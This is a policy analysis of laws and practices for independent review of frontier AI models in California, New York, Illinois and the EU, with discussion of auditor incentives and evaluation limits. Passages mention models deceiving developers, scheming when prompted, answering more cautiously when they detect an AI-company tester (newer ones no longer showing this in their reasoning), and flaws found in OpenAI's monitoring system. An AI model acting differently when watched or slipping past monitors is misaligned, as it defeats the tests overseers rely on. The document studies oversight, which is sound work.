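A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds and uses third parties to assess risks. It must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

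The law defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model could do so by giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. Help that is meaningful to a novice might not meet that standard. However, developers have to summarise every assessment of catastrophic risk they make under their frameworks, so they can't leave out a test just because its result is reassuring.

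A developer may redact a published document where necessary for any of five reasons:

- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its own cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect US national security
- to comply with federal or state law

The list does not include embarrassment or commercial sensitivity in general. But much commercially sensitive material could still qualify as a trade secret, which is roughly any information that is valuable because competitors do not know it.

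SB 53 requires the developer to describe the nature of each redaction and its justification, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. It does not assign anyone to check the redactions or require the developer to send the full text to the state. The retained copy would matter mainly if the attorney general investigated.

Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can also leave out a score without marking the omission, as Anthropic did with some of the evidence behind its risk reports. The main safeguard is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

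Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the office will publish anonymised information about incidents each year from 2027.

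The definition of an incident requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, so a dangerous test result alone does not qualify. The state may therefore learn of a finding about a released model from the same public report as everyone else. If the company uses a model only in-house, the state receives a summary and the public receives nothing. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 does not specify what information about internal models developers should disclose.

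Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

Employees could alert the attorney general to a misleading report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The clause does not mention outside evaluators, so it does not clearly protect the kind of contact with METR at issue in OpenAI's dismissals.

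According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns.

### California's rules for verifiers and auditors

In September 2026 California again addressed outside review, with two laws that leave it voluntary. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria. The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire a verifier, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

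Each designated verifier must report to the agency and the legislature every year. The report covers the verifier's standards and methods, and any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. The verifier may redact the report on almost the same grounds that SB 53 allows developers, but must describe the redactions.

This gives the verifier a right to redact a report about itself. SB 813 does not require verifiers to publish what they find in a developer's models, or give them a right to publish it over the developer's objection. Whether a verifier can publish its findings will depend on its contract, as it does for METR. The agency must consider whether a verifier is free from the developer's control in reaching its conclusions, but a verifier with that freedom may still be unable to publish them.

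The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March 2026 draft that prohibited auditors from disclosing information without authorisation. Such a rule protects trade secrets, but it also requires a registered auditor who finds a dangerous result to get permission before telling the public.

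### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in 2025, then repealed and replaced the text before it took effect. The new version applies from 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that legislators replaced much of the original with California's language but kept several important provisions.

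The transparency duties largely follow SB 53. Large developers publish a framework and reports on new models, and they make their own redactions. They also send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk.

New York gives developers less time to report incidents. They have 72 hours from when they determine or reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests.

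The law also gives this work to a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, which can make rules. Large developers must register and help pay for the system. A specialist office may be better able than California's emergency service to notice a vague summary, but it has no automatic right to an unredacted report on every model.

Neither New York nor California requires independent audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

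### Illinois' annual audit

Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, was the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions, and adds a yearly audit of whether the developer has complied with them. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay them, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

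The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of any documents the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, without taking notes or making copies, and to keep them confidential.

The audit must assess compliance with the whole section of the law that contains the transparency duties. That section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and limits redactions to those that are necessary. An auditor who has read the unredacted text could report that the developer redacted a passage without a valid reason, or that its public account of a biology test was misleading. This is the closest any of the three states comes to an outside check on redactions.

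The report must describe any material deviations from the law, the methods used and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the auditor criticises a redaction, the developer can redact the criticism too, if it has a lawful ground and describes the redaction. The law does not give the auditor a right to object in public or to state whether the missing passages matter. METR can do both under its October agreement with Anthropic.

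The developer sends state officials the redacted report, so they do not automatically see more than the public does. Even if they request the report, they receive it "with redactions". The law exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, but it does not require the developer to provide it.

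Illinois law requires an audit every year, so the public will at least notice if a report is missing. Failing to have an audit is a violation, which carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union gives its regulator much more information. The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

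The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must find another way to show the Commission that they comply. The Code's chapter on safety and security lists biological weapons among the risks that signatories must assess. Under the Code, a model poses this risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for attackers. That wording describes meaningful help to a novice better than California's "expert-level assistance" does.

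A signatory writes a Model Report for each of these models and gives it to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market, although it can sometimes send an interim version first. The signatory may redact this copy only where national security law requires it.

In the report, the developer must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. This addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint that companies do not explain which result would have changed their minds, although the explanation goes to the regulator and need not be made public. The developer must also include at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random, which makes it harder to show only the model's most reassuring answers. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

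The Code also requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in the passage that Charnock and colleagues quote. There are two exceptions:

- The new model is at least as safe, with regard to the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

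Under the second exception, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception is more worrying because the developer makes the comparison itself, and could wrongly judge a model similarly safe if its tests underestimate the model's capabilities. A developer that uses no outside evaluator must justify this in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least question the reasoning.

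The public receives less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material if publishing it would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, a broader category than California's trade secrets. A published summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the results and safeguards.

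The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, although models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for supplying it with misleading information.

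With both the full reports and the published summaries, the AI Office could compare the two across developers, much as Turner and his colleagues compared drug trials in the FDA's files with the published versions. But the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and does not require them to tell the public when a summary is misleading.

### One finding under four regimes

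Suppose that in 2028, when all four sets of rules apply, a developer that has signed the EU Code tests a new model before release. Novices complete a difficult step in producing a known pathogen in 60% of attempts with the model and 20% without it. The developer concludes that the model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon, adds a classifier and releases the model in all four places.

| Regime | What a citizen learns | What the regulator learns | What an auditor or evaluator learns |
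|---|---|---|---|
| California | That the model reached a biology threshold, in summary, and how far outsiders took part in testing | The same, plus a confidential summary of any risk from internal use | Nothing by right; a hired verifier sees what its contract allows |
| New York | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California, with a specialist office to read it | Nothing by right |
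| Illinois | The same summary, then a redacted audit report | The same redacted audit report, plus a confidential summary of any risk from internal use | The unredacted documents and the evidence needed to check compliance |
| European Union | A high-level description of the results and safeguards, if publication is necessary to address the risk | The full Model Report, including samples from the test | Enough access to test the model, unless an exception applies |

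The citizen might never see the 60% and 20% figures. The developer could probably satisfy the American laws with a sentence such as "the model gave novices meaningful help with a known biological threat", and would not have to redact anything. If it published the details of the test, it could properly remove the step itself on public-safety grounds.

The timing also differs. The AI Office would normally have the full report by the release date. The Illinois audit is annual, so if the developer released the model just after an audit, the public might wait more than a year for the next report.

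The case is harder if the developer concludes from the same figures that the model has not reached the threshold. It might argue that the novices would have failed at a later step. A citizen in any of the four places would then read that the model was below the threshold, perhaps without the evidence against this conclusion.

The attorney general of California or New York would need a reason to look into whether the statement was misleading, and the developer could reply that its interpretation was reasonable and made in good faith. The Illinois auditor could examine the scores and check whether the developer had followed its own framework, but may find no clear breach if the framework defines the threshold as "meaningful help" without numbers. The AI Office could go further by challenging the developer's judgement, ordering its own tests and restricting the model.

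If the company kept the model in-house, the state laws would not entitle the public to a report about it. The states would receive confidential summaries, and the Illinois auditor could still check whether the developer had followed its rules for internal use. In the EU, a developer must deliver a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. Reports on released models must describe how the company uses those models in its own development work, but readers would learn little from them about a separate model kept in-house.

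### Who has the final decision on publication

In all four jurisdictions, the developer prepares the public text and makes the first decision on what to remove. None of their laws lets an outsider decide whether a withheld finding becomes public.

| Regime | Outsiders who are sure to see the full text | Who can challenge a redaction | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | The attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation |
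| New York | None | The attorney general, in court | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | The auditor | The auditor, in a report the developer can redact; the attorney general, in court | $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union | The AI Office | The Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A court could provide an outside judgement on disclosure by ruling that a redaction was unnecessary, but the ruling would probably come long after the release. California's penalty clause provides for a fine and does not mention an order to publish the redacted passage, so a rich developer might prefer to pay.

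The Code's rules on models already on the market come closest to giving outsiders the final word. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions. One condition is that they follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure must not allow the developer to delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary.

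This rule limits a developer's power to veto publication, which no American state law does. One reason it allows for a longer wait is that publication would materially increase the systemic risk, and a developer could argue this about almost any detailed finding on biological weapons. The rule also covers only the evaluators' own findings, so it does not let them release the developer's test results.

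### The federal bill and the state laws

The FRONTIER Act, one of the three bills in Congress for a federal regulator, was still a proposal in December 2026. If it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The voluntary White House accord does not replace any state law.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer despite strong opposition from the administration, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

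The states have also planned for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Illinois can let developers follow federal rules in place of its own, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal law that explicitly overrode state law could remove both that condition and Illinois's audit requirement, which is the only one in any state.

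## Who pays the reviewers, and other practical obstacles

Illinois requires an annual audit but lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Evaluators who accept no fees also have conflicts of interest, because they depend on developers for access and often recruit from them.

### The reviewers' own interests

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about fees. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions of dollars consulting for the company and, by the paper's account, ignored signs of fraud. Accenture now has a similar mix of roles at Anthropic. It has agreed to evaluate Anthropic from the inside, and it also works with another part of the company to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, according to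 NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The press releases about the evaluation did not mention the potential conflict.

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It also took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. But it uses a lot of free computing power from developers and needs their permission to test unreleased models. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that this dependence gives it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with them. A developer can influence a reviewer without paying it, and readers will find that influence harder to spot than a fee.

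METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators who used to work for a developer may still hold its shares, and others may hope to work there later. Moving evaluators into a company's offices could strengthen these ties. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to make friends at staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. Yet he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and keeping auditors at a distance would limit that access.

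Other interests push reviewers towards alarm. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that frightening results about a model's abilities get the most attention, and that developers benefit from them too. He also points out that the same donors fund evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for more evaluation. His example of a damaging overlap is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft an earlier California AI bill, SB 1047, while involved with the for-profit testing company Gray Swan. Leicht says the overlap was eventually remedied but arguably reduced political support for the bill.

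A reviewer who benefits from alarming findings can still be a useful check on a developer that wants to reassure people. The check is weaker when the developer wants its model to look powerful, because both may then benefit from exaggerating what the model can do.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether different rules make auditors more honest comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law requires many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years. The sample contained all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and the researchers randomly chose about half for the new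 system. It had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Other plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, which was usually too little to cover the cost of taking all the readings.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
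- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so the plant appeared to comply without standing out. This pattern was especially clear for airborne particles.

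| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors reported as just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the reduction cannot be entirely due to honest firms being more likely to join.

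Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, accounted for most of the reduction. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1% of readings are capped.

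Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each change contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had their own effect. That evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly choose which auditors received the payments.

### What the experiment suggests for AI

The experiment shows that the same firms can report more honestly when the client no longer chooses or pays them and someone checks their work. It also casts doubt on weaker safeguards, because false reporting was common even though Gujarat already certified its auditors, could remove those who cheated, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Illinois forbids payments that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor there can still lose the next contract. The state could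 strengthen its law by assigning the auditors itself and having a second team repeat a random sample of their tests.

The analogy with AI is weak. Engineers can measure pollution with standard equipment, so a second reading gives good evidence of whether the first was honest. With AI, two careful teams can reach different results on the same model, as happened with the biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a few organisations may be qualified to test how much a model could help with biological weapons, which would leave few to choose from when assigning reviewers at random.

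Fees are also a smaller part of the problem in AI. Paying reviewers centrally would change little for METR, which takes no money from developers. A guaranteed right of access would matter more, because a developer could no longer respond to a critical report by refusing the next review.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Koivula and Tlaie want leading AI companies to pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimated in 2025 that this would come to about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Companies would no longer pay their assessors directly, but they could still stop contributing if they disliked the results, which a compulsory levy would prevent. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, start the fund,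 but the Forum would have to give up control for the fund to be credible.

Taxes could also pay for reviews. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for public evaluation institutes that are legally protected from developers' interests. The White House halted CAISI's reports, so the law would also need to protect these institutes from government officials. Short grants are a poor substitute for steady funding. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which focuses on Africa, finds that such grants can support good individual evaluations but not the permanent teams needed to monitor models across updates.

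Koivula and Tlaie also favour rotating assessors after a set period, so that none comes to depend on a single company. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, and a new embedded team needs time to learn how the developer's systems work. Replacing a few team members at a time would preserve more of that knowledge than replacing the whole organisation.

Cooling-off periods are meant to keep reviewers from being lenient with a company in the hope of a future job there. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators mainly to stop secrets from reaching rivals. To reduce leniency, the rule would also have to cover jobs at the company under review. Either version could make recruitment harder, so evaluators might need higher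 pay.

The easiest remedy is to disclose conflicts of interest. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and had seen many of the problems and solutions before it announced a record score in December 2024. A contract barred Epoch from revealing the funding until the announcement. Epoch later said it should have pushed harder for the right to disclose it.

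Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about conflicts of interest and the conditions of each test. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions also cover when a reviewer should step aside and payment that depends on results, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Readers can learn from a disclosure that a conflict exists, but they still have to guess how much it affected the report.

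### Too few people

The head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards were internal. A few outside organisations appear repeatedly, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. A small set of donors, companies and governments provides most of the funding.

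Some evaluators now have substantial budgets. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million donation in October from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Developers still have far greater resources. Koivula and Tlaie put the capital spending of top AI companies in 2025 at $19 billion to $100 billion each, and METR's $71 million is less than 0.4% of the lower figure.

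METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Barnes explains elsewhere that METR has to compete with frontier developers for staff because it needs people who might otherwise work for them.

The shortage of experts makes strict independence rules hard to meet. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. One solution is to let specialists with declared ties help run the tests while people without ties draw the conclusions. Universities and government agencies can take on some of the work. AI models can also help, but people have to check their output, as the Hugging Face inquiry showed.

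### Too little time

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio received only four. The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed that it had to reduce the scope of its work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

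A rushed test can reveal a danger, but finding none in four days is weak evidence that none exists. Evaluators also often receive too little access and information, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

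The best way to give reviewers enough time is to start the review before the final version of the model exists. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and would already know the company's systems when the release approaches. A law or contract could guarantee other reviewers a minimum period, with extra time if the developer delivers the model late. Until then, reports can state how much time the reviewers had, as SecureBio's did.

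### Court orders and stolen files

A developer may hesitate to share damaging documents because a court could later order the reviewer to hand them over. A US federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who volunteer for review could face legal risks that other companies avoid by refusing. The concern is a practical one for OpenAI, which California is suing.

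Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators notify the developer of any demand for documents, unless the law forbids notice, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. A complete exemption from court orders would go too far, because it could keep evidence from people harmed by a model. Compulsory reviews would at least remove the advantage companies gain by refusing review.

Reviewers also have to protect their model access and sensitive information from theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A breach could be worse at an evaluator with deep access to an unreleased model, since an intruder might be able to steal the model or remove its safeguards. *Secure Third-Party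 Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on input from 39 experts to set out the risks of different kinds of access and ways to reduce them.

Working on the developer's premises lowers the risk of theft but gives the developer more control. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, OpenAI staff accompanied their researchers, who used company devices that never left the site. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. METR's October terms with Anthropic show that tight security does not require this restriction.

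### Keeping the tests secret

Evaluators have information to protect too. A test loses its value once its questions enter a model's training data, and questions about weapons may be dangerous to release. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. For example, an evaluator may need access to a model without safeguards, while the developer may want to know how the evaluator will test it.

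Most evaluators test commercial models on the developer's servers, where the company could record every question. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator may be unable to check that the company complies. Epoch relied on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the FrontierMath problems, and kept a separate set that OpenAI had not seen. That set stays secret only until someone runs it on the developer's servers, so evaluators need a steady supply of new questions.

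Bucknall and colleagues consider cryptography and special hardware as possible longer-term ways to run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. They also warn that a company could submit one version of a model for testing and release another. A unique identifier for each version would let evaluators confirm that the tested and released versions match without learning how the model works.

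### No agreed standard for a finding

Evaluators do not agree on how to measure some of the dangers, even when they have enough time and access. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the field's standards as still emerging. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is hard to generalize from test results to other situations.

A model may also behave differently depending on who is testing it. In August 2026 the evaluator Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes identified the user in their written reasoning. Newer ones no longer do, according to Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

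People can also interpret the same result differently. Leicht gives the example of a model that schemes against its users after a tester prompts it to. Someone already worried about scheming will see a dangerous ability, while a sceptic will say the model did what the tester asked. He recommends measuring how often models misbehave without such prompting and explaining what harm an ability could cause in practice.

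More precise claims would also help. Mowshowitz reproduces four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Evidence could contradict that claim, whereas a statement that overall risk is low is more open to interpretation. Apollo will still have to define what counts as an attempt.

### Whether reviewers should publish their evidence

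Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" safety is premature, because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. She works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. Her subject is the risk of losing control of AI, and she wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing hypotheses and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. She gives three reasons:

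- Developers could learn from one another's methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and competitive reasons.
- Scientists outside the companies could help to set safety standards, and they have less to gain from moving fast.
- Readers could judge the reviewers, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The third reason is especially relevant to conflicts of interest, because if reviewers publish only a verdict, readers cannot distinguish a careful investigation from a lenient one. Cotra accepts that transparency will never be complete. The Hugging Face report described its methods, for instance, but METR and Redwood did not publish the prompts they gave the AI model that analysed the transcripts.

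Her argument applies less well to biological weapons, because transcripts may contain working instructions. In such cases, reviewers could publish the number of participants, the scoring rules and the results. A second vetted group could read the transcripts and say publicly whether it agrees. This would test the reviewers' judgement without publishing the instructions.

Trade secrets are a more common obstacle. A reviewer can commit to openness and still need a company's permission to disclose information, as METR's redacted November analysis of research at Anthropic showed.

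### Whether companies act on the findings

The Gujarat plants had a strong reason to respond to accurate audits, because the regulator could disconnect their electricity. Most AI developers have faced no comparable threat. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard, November 2026) examined what happened after outsiders reported problems. It covered 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

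Using the companies' own safety policies as a guide, they judged that 211 of these described a credible hazard in an identifiable model or developer. Of the 179 that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211, but only one case of binding action.

The 86% may include problems that companies fixed quietly, because the study counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the outside finding. The public cannot tell a quiet fix from neglect, and sometimes the evaluators can't either. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the flaws they found in its production safeguards, but the two evaluators said they had not verified this.

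The study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs. A simple version would require the developer to reply publicly by a fixed date and let the evaluator repeat the test.

### The case against evaluations

Leicht fears that people will learn to ignore evaluations that have no consequences. If companies keep releasing models after alarming results and no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can use that record to dismiss a later, more serious warning. He suggests that someone turn each set of results into a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to unrestricted release. Readers could later check whether the warning was justified. Evaluators or someone else would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which a test cannot determine.

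*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations do more harm than good. It claims that evaluations make sense only if regulation forces companies to act on the results, yet they draw money and talent away from campaigns for such regulation. It also says insiders have told the author that they cannot criticise AI companies publicly without losing access to models.

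METR's disclosure about cordial relations supports part of that last complaint. But METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence and reported unwelcome facts about OpenAI, and both companies later gave it further access. One commenter on the essay pointed to laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and believed that evaluators had often helped get regulation passed. Another argued that legislators can more easily require outside tests if organisations already know how to run them. The audits in Illinois and the EU's rules on external evaluators are at least consistent with that view.

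The essay's most serious objection is that developers should have to show that their work will not cause a catastrophe, whereas evaluations let them continue until someone else demonstrates a danger. The first commenter replied that the law treats most new products the same way until legislators change it. American drug makers did not have to prove that their products were both safe and effective until 1962, after a public outcry and decades of weaker rules. If AI developers had to meet a similar standard, they would draft the proof themselves, and someone without their stake in the answer would still have to check it.
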